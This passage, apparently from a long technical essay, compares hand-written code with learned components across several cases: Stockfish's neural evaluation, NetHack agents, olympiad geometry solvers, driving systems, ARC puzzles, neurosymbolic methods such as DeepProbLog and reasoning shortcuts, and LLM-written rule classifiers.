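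Sutton's argument is less useful for choosing between rules and learning for a particular subtask. It predicts the direction of change over decades, but not which parts of a system will change or when, and it is no reason to replace the eight-line table behind an insurance rule.

### Stockfish, half learned and half coded

Chess offers a much clearer comparison because the developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine stronger than any human, replaced the code for a single subtask and measured the result. Stockfish's search explores possible moves and replies using alpha-beta, a method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Its evaluation scores each position where the search stops to show which side is better and by how much.

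Until 2020, the chess engine Stockfish evaluated positions with handwritten code. Experts wrote formulas for concepts such as king safety, and volunteers' computers tested proposed changes over thousands of games. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced that on 6 August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that could also evaluate positions. They trained it on millions of positions that an engine had scored by searching ahead to a moderate depth, so it predicts the result of a search without running one. The network is fast enough for an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only a few of its inputs, and most of the arithmetic from the previous position can be reused.

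In a test of 60,000 fast games between the two versions, the one with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. In this chess rating system, a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. A test with twice the thinking time and eight processor threads showed a gain of 89 points. Both versions used the same search, and the hand-written evaluation had been tuned for years, so this is among the fairest measurements on record of the gap between code and learning.

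Stockfish 12, released in September 2020 with the network, was about 130 Elo points stronger than version 11, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The developers kept the old evaluation for another three years in case it could still help, then deleted it in July 2023. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) explains that the old evaluation made up roughly a quarter of the program's code and no longer mattered for playing strength, although it was probably the best of its kind. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first official version without it and was up to 27 Elo points stronger than version 16.

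The final gap between the two evaluations was about 250 points, according to the project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Some of the growth from 90 to 250 occurred because the developers had frozen the hand-written evaluation and went on improving the network. If they had put the same work into the hand-written evaluation, the gap would presumably be smaller, though nobody seems to think it would have closed.

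Stockfish's search is still code. It examines over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to the notes on version 18. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) lists version 19 under 5 September 2026. According to Stockfish's release notes, version 19 gains up to 44 points over version 18, and its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions.

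### NetHack, where rules won

NetHack is a computer game from the 1980s in which the player explores a dungeon of about 50 levels, retrieves an amulet and climbs back out. The game generates a new dungeon each time, death is final, and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps. In 2021 a group led by Facebook AI Research ran a contest for programs that play it, with separate prizes for those that used neural networks and those that didn't. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

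Rule-based programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry, by a team called RAPH. Even RAPH's entry was mostly code. It used written rules for exploring, eating and managing equipment, and a trained network only for fighting monsters. No program came close to winning the game. A typical human win scores in the millions, and the organisers considered 5,300 only just above a beginner's score.

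AutoAscend's code records everything the character has seen and switches from exploration to combat when a monster appears, and from combat to emergency healing when the character is close to death. Its rules for food, for example, have the character eat fresh, safe corpses until full. If there are none and the character is hungry, it eats rations. If it is fainting, it prays, unless it has prayed in the last 500 turns.

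Hambro and colleagues think the rules won because programmers could write their knowledge of the game into a strategy, while nobody had a good way to give that knowledge to a network. A decision about food may also matter thousands of steps later, and a program that learns by trial and error has trouble working out which of its many actions led to the result. Kakao Brain's purely neural entry trained each of its networks on ten billion steps of play and still lost to the rule-based entries.

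The gap has since narrowed, though it is hard to say by how much. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, recorded AutoAscend's games and trained networks to imitate them. These beat earlier neural agents, but making them larger was not enough to catch up with AutoAscend. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, started with a similar network, trained on 115 billion steps of AutoAscend's play. They then trained it on its own games, with a penalty for drifting away from what it had copied, and its score rose from about 5,000 to over 10,000. That is higher than AutoAscend's median in the contest, but they tested only the human Monk, which is among the easier characters, while the contest made programs play every type.

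Recent LLM agents make the comparison less clear because many of them play partly through code. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored about 1,279 with code-based skills and 233 when it chose each basic action itself. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote its own tools and its average score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000, but only as a Valkyrie, another easy character. The undated *NetHack Learning Environment* page in the documentation for BALROG, a set of game benchmarks, still lists a hand-coded program as the best agent.

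### Olympiad geometry

Geometry problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, often require the solver to add a point or line that isn't given. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, combines a coded deduction engine with a language model trained on 100 million artificial examples. The engine applies geometric rules until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new facts. If it runs out, the language model adds a point and the engine runs again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past IMO problems. DeepMind reported that the best older algebraic technique, Wu's method, solved ten.

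Wu's method translates a diagram into polynomial equations, then mechanically eliminates variables to check whether the conclusion follows. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran it in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* and solved 15 of the 30 problems, even though their software could not express four of the problems. On a laptop, 14 of the 15 took under five seconds. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, without the language model, together solved 21. Two of the 15 had defeated the full AlphaGeometry, so the full system and Wu's method together solved 27.

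In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), Duan, Liang and colleagues replaced the language model with a few hand-written preferences for which points to add, such as a point where three or more existing lines meet or a midpoint that falls on an existing circle. Their program, HAGeo, finds such points by numerical calculation, picks some at random and tries up to 4,096 combinations. It solved 28 of the 30 problems without a neural network. Adding points entirely at random solved 25. Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which reduced that system's total to 24.

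Duan and colleagues had also rebuilt the deduction engine to run about 20 times faster, so the result does not quite show that hand-written preferences beat a trained model. On a larger set of 409 problems, AlphaGeometry solved 177, random points with the new engine solved 204, and HAGeo solved 263 with the same number of attempts. The difference between 204 and 263 shows the effect of the preferences alone. The difference between 177 and 204 suggests that much of AlphaGeometry's disadvantage came from its slower engine, since few people would expect random guesses to be better than a trained model's.

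Random guesses do so well here because a bad guess wastes only a little time. The engine either proves the conclusion or fails to, and a useless extra point can't make a false statement true. With a reliable checker and a fast engine, a program can tolerate thousands of bad guesses.

The learned approach has since moved ahead again. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the second version solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first, after improvements to the language models and the engine. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, puts HAGeo and AlphaGeometry2 at gold-medal level. At the 2025 olympiad, models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems by writing proofs in ordinary language, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). They used no separate geometry engine.

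Those models also read the questions, while the code was competitive at the subtask that comes after reading. HAGeo starts from a problem already written in a formal geometric language, and translating problems into that language took a lot of work. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate problems from English, fewer than 20% of the translations passed a numerical check, and people corrected many of the rest by hand.

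### Driving

Automated driving is the most prominent current case, and companies still disagree about how much of the system should be learned. For years Tesla used networks to recognise lanes, vehicles and traffic lights, and C++ code to decide how the car should respond. Version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached many customers in early 2024, replaced over 300,000 lines of code for city streets with a single network trained on millions of video clips, according to its release notes. The network turns camera images into driving decisions without a hand-written planner.

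Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also relies on a large trained model. But the design it described in December 2025 keeps explicit intermediate results, such as a list of nearby objects and the layout of the road, and the model produces signals for validating a planned path. Engineers can inspect these results or write checks against them, which is much harder when the only output is a steering command.

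Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, has argued for putting safety rules outside the network. In 2017 its researchers published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for when a car is in a dangerous position. The minimum distance behind another car is

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

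or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time and *a* is the most it might accelerate before reacting. The rear car will then brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder, and the front car can't brake harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>. If both cars travel at 30 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second, *a* = 3, *b*<sub>min</sub> = 4 and *b*<sub>max</sub> = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 83 metres. A few lines of code can apply the formula, and anyone who accepts the assumptions can prove that it prevents a rear-end collision. The speeds and the actual distance, however, come from learned components that interpret the sensors.

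No margin can be reported for driving because the companies' accident records can't isolate the effect of replacing a coded planner. Tesla relies on cameras while Waymo adds lidar (laser ranging) and radar, and the companies operate in different places under different supervision. All three use learned perception but disagree about what should come after it.

### How the candidate predictors do

The table sets the clearer cases against the properties that might have predicted them.

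| Subtask | Ambiguous raw input? | Can people state what is correct? | Supply of examples | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing antibiotics from typed findings | No | Mostly | Small | Code, at specialists' level |
| Configuring computers | No | Yes, at great length | Not needed | Code |
| Speech, translation, object recognition | Yes | No | Small, later large | Learning |
| Evaluating chess positions | No | Yes, but computing it takes too long | Unlimited | Learning |
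| Searching chess moves | No | Yes | Unlimited | Code |
| Playing NetHack | No | Only through the final score | Unlimited | Code in 2021, unclear now |
| Choosing extra points in geometry | No | Yes, a program checks the proof | Unlimited | Close, with learning now ahead |

*Perceptual ambiguity* is the best predictor of where learning won. Learned components won by large margins on every subtask with ambiguous input. Learned evaluation also won in chess, even though a chess position is unambiguous. *Computing time* explains that exception, because a complete search would take too long.

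*Specification length* is a weaker predictor than one might expect. XCON's thousands of rules made it expensive, but they worked because somebody could establish what each rule should be. Length seems to rule out code mainly when people can't state the specification's entries, and in those cases length is hard to distinguish from ambiguity.

*Data availability* helps explain when learning won, but not in which fields. Learning needed the Canadian parliament's bilingual records for translation and a million labelled pictures for object recognition. NetHack can supply as many games as anyone wants, but in 2021 that wasn't enough for learning to win. *Ease of checking* made geometry tractable for both approaches, which supports the earlier suspicion that easy checking favours automation in general.

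The NetHack case suggests that the delay between an action and its effect also belongs on the list of properties. When the delay is long and people already know good strategies, coding those strategies by hand can work better than training a network to discover them. This advantage may be temporary, since later networks avoided the problem by first learning to imitate the rule-based program.

### How much weight the cases can bear

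These verdicts were made in hindsight, and with only seven rows, someone could find a rule to fit almost any outcome. Speech, translation and vision also all switched to deep networks within about five years, using similar hardware and ideas, so they are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be.

The learned systems also received more effort than the code, because people who build a learned system have little reason to spend months improving the code they compare it with. DeepMind credited Wu's method with ten problems, but Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it. DeepMind's own hand-written rules for adding points solved 18, and Duan and colleagues reached 28 with better rules and a faster engine. Chess shows a similar effect. When the author of a hobby engine called Ratsu replaced its hand-written evaluation with a network, the engine gained 331 points against its previous version,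 according to a post in the forum thread *New engine releases & news H1 2026*. Stockfish gained about 90 from the same kind of change. The two tests differ in other ways, but Ratsu's old evaluation had probably received much less work. A study of Ratsu alone would have greatly overstated the limits of code.

Computing power also changed. By 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues had neural networks reading handwritten digits, using the same basic design that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. If the contest had taken place in 2000, coded features would probably have won, and the result would have looked like evidence that object recognition didn't need learned features. The 2021 NetHack result could turn out to be misleading in the same way.

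Finally, histories of AI are mostly about subtasks that were hard to code. They leave out payroll software, compilers and tax calculators, because ordinary programming worked and nobody set up a contest. Failed attempts to replace working code with a network are also rarely published. Counting famous cases therefore exaggerates how often learning beats hand-written code across software as a whole. The NetHack Challenge is valuable partly because its organisers fixed the scoring in advance and ranked rule-based and learned programs together, so the result would have been published whichever side had won.

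## Experiments that separate perception from computation

The histories of chess, speech and translation compare systems that different people built with unequal effort. A fairer test would use the same network and training puzzles, and change only whether the network writes a program or gives the answer directly. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*.

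### One network, two kinds of output

Li and colleagues used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by putting a yellow cell at each corner of every red one. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and fill in the result cell by cell. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

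*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For years, the best systems relied on code rather than deep learning. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of grid operations, while no deep-learning entry scored above 1%.

Li and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open LLM, either to write a Python function that carries out the hidden rule, which they call induction, or to output the missing grid directly, which they call transduction. To get enough training puzzles, they wrote 100 programs by hand, each with a rule and a generator of random starting grids. They then used LLMs to vary and recombine these programs to make 100,000 new puzzles.

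The code-writing network produces many programs, and ordinary software runs each one on the example pairs and discards those that get any pair wrong. A directly predicted grid can't be checked this way, but a prediction is always available. The combined system therefore uses a program if one fits all the examples, and a direct prediction otherwise.

In a larger version with up to 400,000 puzzles, programs solved 152 (38.0%) of ARC's 400 public evaluation puzzles, direct prediction solved 172 (43.0%), and the combination solved 227 (56.75%). So programs solved at least 55 puzzles that direct prediction did not, and direct prediction solved at least 75 that programs did not. The average person solves 60.2% of the puzzles.

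Any two networks will differ somewhat by chance, so Li and colleagues trained many copies of each type from different random starting points. Code-writing networks tended to solve the same puzzles as one another, as did direct predictors, but the two groups tended to solve different puzzles. Some property of a puzzle therefore makes it easier for one approach than for the other.

The team also tested both methods on ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles grouped by the idea they test. Programs did better at counting, while direct prediction did better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. This fits what we would expect if perceptual ambiguity favours direct prediction, but the team recognised the pattern only after seeing the results and had not rated the puzzles for ambiguity in advance. ConceptARC also tests one idea at a time, so programs could not benefit from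 how easily they chain several ideas together.

The 38.0% and 43.0% scores are less comparable than they look. The code-writing network got 20,000 tries per puzzle. The direct predictor got brief extra training on altered copies of each puzzle's examples, and a related step re-ranked its answers. Without these two steps, it scored only 29.1%. The direct predictor also had 100,000 training puzzles that the code-writing network did not. The evidence for a real difference between puzzles comes mainly from the smaller experiment, where both approaches used the same training puzzles.

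The success of programs also depended heavily on the search budget. The official private test allowed much less computing, so the team cut the number of programs to a few hundred per puzzle and dropped the extra training. Programs then solved 4% of the puzzles, direct prediction 18%, and the two together 19%. Judged by that test alone, code would have looked nearly useless for ARC. Too little effort also made handwritten rules look weak in geometry and in some chess engines.

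About 9% of the programs that fit every example gave the wrong answer for the new grid, which is unsurprising when there are only about three examples to fit. For about half of the affected puzzles, most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would have removed the error.

### What ARC results since then add

Those scores are now out of date. By February 2026, a system by the independent researcher Johan Land had solved 94.5% of the semi-private puzzles in the original ARC. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the system and its results on a harder successor designed to resist brute-force program search. It scored 72.9% on that benchmark, compared with 54.2% for the next best entry at the time.

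Land's system uses LLMs from late 2025 to generate up to 29 answers to each puzzle. For eighteen of these, the LLM outputs the answer grid directly, given the puzzle's grids as text for eight and as an image for ten. For the other eleven, it writes Python. Further LLM calls compare all the reasoning and pick two answers.

On the public puzzles, 130 test grids got all 29 attempts, and at least one attempt was right for 108 of them. Land's overlap counts imply that code and direct answers both solved 88 of the 108 (81%), code alone solved 7, and direct answers alone solved 13. In the 2024 experiment, the share solved by both was at most 43%.

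The comparison is rough because the puzzles differ and Land's system made many attempts in each format. But it suggests that the choice between code and direct prediction matters less as models improve. Li and colleagues had noted that, in theory, their two kinds of network should converge with unlimited training data.

The remaining differences look familiar. One puzzle's rule enlarges a small region of the grid, like a magnifying glass. Seven of the ten picture attempts solved it, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the eleven programs. Another puzzle requires tracing a boundary around the grid, and only programs solved it. Land also found that slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones, possibly because exact pictures led the models to read cells one at a time instead of looking at shapes.

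*Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) argues that ARC is mostly perceptual. Cole and Osman reached 58% on the private test with direct prediction and extra training on each puzzle. In their early trials, writing code worked less well, because a program has to state everything explicitly, contain no syntax errors and work on every input. Even so, their network did best when it learned to predict both the answer grid and the names of the code functions that had generated the puzzle.

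Chollet, by contrast, suggested from the start that ARC could be treated as a test of program writing. Informed people disagree about whether ARC puzzles are perceptual, so perceptual ambiguity is hard to use as a predictor.

ARC is also limited as evidence about where learned components are needed, because nearly all of its puzzles can be solved by a program. People have written programs for all 400 public training puzzles, and LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used an LLM to produce programs for over 90% of the 400 evaluation puzzles. So even the puzzles that favour direct prediction can mostly be hand-coded in the sense used here, though it is difficult to find the right program from three examples. The grids are also clean tables of numbers, without the blur of a photograph.

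LeGris and colleagues also found short programs that reproduce about half of the wrong answers given by more than 1,700 people. Of the reproduced errors, 1.7% came from rules that fit every example and differed from the intended rule only on the new grid. A person who gives such an answer has arguably made no mistake, because the examples didn't fully specify the rule. This must also explain some of the failures among the 9% of programs that fit the examples but gave a wrong answer.

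### A network that reads and a program that adds

In Li's experiment, each approach had to solve a whole puzzle. A neurosymbolic system instead divides one task, usually using a neural network to process the raw input and explicit rules or a program to do the rest. The standard example is DeepProbLog (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), a programming language that extends an existing logic language by letting its programs call neural networks.

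In their best-known test, the input is two images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the correct output is the sum of the digits. The program has one rule, which calls a network to read each image and then adds the two digits. For each image, the network gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The training examples include only the sums, not the individual digits.

If *p*<sub>1</sub>(*i*) is the probability that the first image shows *i*, and *p*<sub>2</sub> is the same for the second image, the program computes the probability of a sum *s* as

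*P*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>1</sub>(*i*) · *p*<sub>2</sub>(*s* − *i*)

Suppose that the images show a 3 and a 5, and that the half-trained network is unsure about both. It gives the first image a probability of 0.6 for 3 and 0.4 for 8, and the second 0.7 for 5 and 0.3 for 6. One training step then works as follows:

1. The program looks for pairs of digits that add up to 8, the correct sum. Only 3 + 5 has any probability, so *P*(8) = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
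2. The program works out how *P*(8) would change with each of the network's outputs. A small increase in the probability of 3 for the first image raises *P*(8) by 0.7 times as much. A small increase in the probability of 5 for the second raises it by 0.6 times as much. An increase in the probability of 8 for the first image has no effect, because the second image would then have to be a 0.
3. Gradient descent carries these numbers back into the network and adjusts its weights, so that it leans more towards 3 and 5. The program itself stays the same.

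*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compares DeepProbLog with a network that predicts the sum directly from the two images. The paper also includes a version of the task with two-digit numbers.

| Task | Training examples | Network alone | Network and program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit sums | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| One-digit sums | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One-digit sums | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
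| Two-digit sums | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two-digit sums | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two-digit sums | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

The program helps most when data is scarce, because the combined system only has to learn to recognize ten digits, while the network alone has to learn what to do with a hundred pairs of digits, or ten thousand pairs of two-digit numbers. With 300 examples, however, the combined system's accuracy varied by about 25 percentage points between runs.

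A digit reader trained on one-digit sums also scored 93.4% on two-digit sums with no further training. This is close to the 94.5% expected if all the errors came from misread digits. The reader's 97.2% accuracy on one-digit sums, which use two images, implies about 98.6% per image, and two-digit sums use four images. The program introduces no errors, but it can't correct a misread digit.

Code can also apply what a network learns from small inputs to much larger ones. In another test, a network learned to decide whether to swap two neighbouring numbers, and code supplied the rest of a standard sorting procedure. After training on lists of two numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error.

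These experiments show how much is lost by learning a step that could have been coded. Nobody tried to read the digits with handwritten rules, so the experiments support only half of the case for using perceptual ambiguity as a predictor. The evidence that ambiguous steps should be learned comes from comparisons such as the regex studies of medical notes.

### Whether the code survives training

Other neurosymbolic designs differ in whether any code remains after training. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes a range from systems that store their reasoning in a network's weights to models that write Python and call an interpreter. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) compares DeepProbLog's approach with three others in more detail.

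*Semantic Loss* uses the rule only during training, as a penalty on outputs that break it. The finished system consists entirely of weights and may break the rule on new inputs. *Logic Tensor Networks* replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can work with the rule. The finished networks still use the rule when running but can contradict it. *Abductive learning* works backwards from the correct answer to find the symbols closest to the network's output that would have given that answer, then trains the network on them as labels. The rule can be any ordinary program, because gradient descent doesn't have to pass through it.

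DeepProbLog and abductive learning keep a rule that computes the final answer, while Semantic Loss does not. This difference matters more than the accuracy scores for anyone who wants code that outsiders can check. A system described as "neurosymbolic" may therefore have no such code. One drawback of DeepProbLog is that it may have to add up a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of symbols, though clever compilation often avoids this.

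### Right answers from the wrong symbols

Early on, DeepProbLog's developers noticed a problem with a task in which the network was given three images, the third showing the sum of the first two, but never a written number. The network soon learned to label every digit 0, which satisfied the program's addition rule because 0 + 0 = 0.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of failure, which they call a reasoning shortcut, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. The program and the final answers are correct, but the network has learned the wrong meanings for its symbols. More training of the same kind can't fix this, because the system already gets the best possible score.

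A network trained only on the sums of digit images can get every training sum right while misreading the digits. Suppose there are two training examples, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The network can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9 if it reads the 5 as the digit that brings the sum to 9, which gives ten possibilities. It can likewise read the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, which gives six. Together these make 60 combinations that produce the correct sums, only one of which reads the digits correctly.

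More examples help in this case, but not always. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on all 100 possible pairs of digits, using DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. Of the systems with nearly perfect scores, 83% to 100% had learned a shortcut. The networks received both images at once, so a network could output 0 and 9 for a 4 and a 5, for example. When the team made each network process the images separately, the shortcuts disappeared.

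Reading the digits separately was not enough once the training data had gaps. The team next trained on 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd. The Semantic Loss version got nearly every sum right (F1 score of 0.993) but misread practically every digit (F1 score of 0.002).

The same thing can happen with a safety rule. Suppose a car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light, and its network learns only from correct decisions to stop or go. The network can report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, and the car will still stop every time. Any explanation the car gives for those stops will be false, because it will cite a red light that isn't there. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians during emergencies.

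Marconato and colleagues found a milder version of this with real driving scenes. DeepProbLog had to predict 21 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the road was clear, and use them to choose among four actions. Its F1 score was 0.714 for the actions but only 0.394 for the facts.

### Remedies

One remedy is to train the same network on several tasks. In the example with 60 readings, suppose the system must also predict the product of each pair. The values it assigns to 4 and 5 must then add up to 9 and multiply to 20, so the only remaining mistake is to swap them. The same is true of 3 and 2, so four of the 60 readings remain. Marconato and colleagues tried this with a few pairs of digits. The F1 score on the digits was about zero with sums alone and between 0.98 and 1.00 with both sums and products.

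Another remedy is to label some of the symbols directly. In the small example, labeling the 4 and the 3 is enough, since the sums determine the rest. In the test with even and odd pairs, however, labeling some of the digits did little for two of the three designs. The labels worked well for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks only with a penalty for overusing a few digits, and this combination raised their digit scores to 0.88 and 0.99. No combination raised Semantic Loss's score above 0.62.

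On the driving scenes, labels raised DeepProbLog's score for the facts from 0.394 to 0.605, but its score for the actions fell from 0.714 to 0.682. A developer who compared only the action scores would have picked the version that scored lower on the facts.

More recent methods need fewer labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) has the network compare each input with labelled examples, and one example per symbol can be enough. This raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for the symbols from 0.04 to 0.96 on the test with even and odd digits, and from 0.25 to 0.94 on a logic task with coloured shapes. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reduced shortcuts on digit tasks by tying each network output to a single symbol in the logic, instead of passing on a spread of probabilities as earlier methods did.

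People can also identify some shortcut risks before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If two symbols can trade places without changing any answer, a network can't learn which is which from correct answers. The pedestrian and the red light are symmetric in this way. So are a BMI of at least 30 and failed step therapy in the insurance rule, because a patient without diabetes needs both.

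### Where the two parts meet

The experiments suggest that, at the extremes, perceptual ambiguity predicts well whether a subtask needs a learned component or can be written as code. Few people would write rules to read handwriting, and the results for two-digit sums show that learning addition from pictures is wasteful. Ambiguity is a much less useful predictor in between, where the input is clean but the concept is vague, as in many ARC puzzles. For these puzzles, the better choice has changed with the search budget and the strength of the model, and Land's best results came from trying both approaches. Medical notes, whose characters are exact but whose meanings are loosely expressed, probably belong in this middle range too.

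Even when the division is right, someone has to check that the symbols the network passes to the code have the meanings the code relies on. Correct final decisions are weak evidence of this, as the insurance workflow shows. Its rule distinguishes eight kinds of patient, approving five and denying three. A network that learns to read charts only from past approvals and denials could describe each approved kind as any of the five, and each denied kind as any of the three, and still get every decision right. It could, for example, record every approved patient as diabetic. The counting method of Marconato and colleagues gives 5<sup>5</sup> × 3<sup>3</sup> = 84,375 such ways to describe the patients, only one of which is correct for all of them.

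With digits, reading each image separately removed many of the shortcuts. Separate reading would also work for the insurance rule if each fact had its own document, because only the correct reading would then remain possible. But a chart mixes all the facts in one text, so labeling the individual fields is more practical.

The workflow that Trooskens and colleagues describe is at less risk than this imaginary network, because its LLM already learned what "diabetes" means in earlier training. The risk would return if someone trained the LLM further with a reward for matching past decisions. A proof that the coverage rule is correct would not remove it, because the proof shows only that the decision follows from the fields. It does not show that the fields match the patient, and nobody has a full specification for that.

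If a program-writing tool relies on a neural network's output, the network's errors can also lead the tool to write the wrong program. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to count the entries above 5 in a handwritten ledger. The user gives the tool a sample list and its correct count, 2. The network misreads a sloppy 0 as an 8, so the correct program returns 3 and the tool rejects it.

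The tool lets the network give a set of likely readings, such as "0 or 8". The correct program returns "2 or 3", which is consistent with the user's answer, so the tool keeps it. It also keeps many wrong programs, which it narrows down by asking the user for another example or for the correct reading of one image. The tool found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, asking about five questions on average. Earlier methods, which relied on the network's first reading, found it in at most 65%.

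The insurance workflow could apply the same idea by letting the LLM answer "unclear" for step therapy and running the rule with both possible answers. If the patient has diabetes, the rule approves the request either way, so nobody needs to check the chart. If the patient has no diabetes and a BMI of 34, the decision depends on the step therapy answer, so a person should read the chart.

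## Experiments in which language models write the code

LLMs can now write and test hundreds of rules for a few dollars, so any gaps between code and learned components that were due only to labour costs should close. Researchers have used LLMs to build classifiers, image features, game players and a scheduler for data centres. Some of the old gaps have closed, but others have barely narrowed.

### Rules for tables

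*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes CLIPPER, which learns a classifier by asking an LLM for one rule at a time. The finished classifier is a list of Python rules, typically 5 to 14, and runs without an LLM.

CLIPPER adapts a 1999 program called SLIPPER, which finds its rules by statistical search. Both use boosting, a procedure that gives more weight to the examples that the existing rules get wrong. For a yes-or-no question, each round works as follows:

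1. CLIPPER draws up to 100 training examples, favouring those with a high weight, and shows them to the LLM with their correct answers.
2. The LLM writes a Python function that picks out a group of examples whose answer is mostly yes. To predict high income, it might pick out married people with a university degree.
3. CLIPPER runs the function on the whole training set. It adds up the weights of the yes examples that the function picks out (*p*) and of the no examples (*q*). The rule gets a vote of α = ½ ln(*p*/*q*), with a small correction to avoid dividing by zero. If the rule separates the two groups less well than a fixed default answer, CLIPPER discards it.
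4. CLIPPER multiplies the weight of each yes example in the group by e<sup>−α</sup> and of each no example by e<sup>α</sup>, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

If *p* is 0.20 and *q* is 0.05, the vote is 0.69. Step 4 therefore halves the weights of the yes examples and doubles those of the no examples, so both groups weigh 0.10. Repeating the same rule would gain nothing, so the next rule must capture a different pattern. To classify a new case, the program adds up the votes of the rules that apply, plus a default vote, and answers yes if the total is positive.

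Kumar and colleagues tested this on eight tables, with questions such as whether a customer will leave a phone company or a defendant will reoffend. They used a small, cheap LLM, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When SLIPPER's search was also limited to 100 examples per round, the LLM's rules had the lower average error at every training size. But SLIPPER can search all the examples at once, and then the winner depends on how many there are. These are the average errors on the seven larger tables:

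| Training examples | LLM, one rule at a time | LLM, whole classifier at once | Statistical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| 250 | 23.2% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| 600 | 22.8% | 24.1% | 22.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.4% | 24.8% | 22.0% |
| 2,000 | 22.2% | 24.2% | 21.3% |

In these runs, the LLM could test a draft condition and get back the weight of the examples it covered. Without that tool, its rules still beat the full statistical search, but only up to about 500 examples. Showing the LLM more examples did not help. On a separate set of tables, raising the sample from 100 to 400 slightly increased the error.

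A list of hints did help, giving the best single condition for each column, as computed by SLIPPER's search. With hints, CLIPPER beat SLIPPER at eight of nine training sizes and lost only at 2,000 examples. The LLM therefore did well on larger tables only when a statistical program had done part of the work. General-purpose coding agents seem to favor the same approach. When Kumar and colleagues gave the whole task to agents such as Claude Code, the agents often wrote a search program and used its results instead of writing rules themselves.

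All these differences are small, and older methods without an LLM do about as well. With 1,200 examples, CLIPPER with hints had an error of 21.7%. Boosted stumps, which add up the votes of single yes-or-no tests, also had 21.7%, and RuleFit, a method from 2008, had 21.8%. Using LLMs to write code easily has therefore hardly changed which subtasks on tabular data can be written as code.

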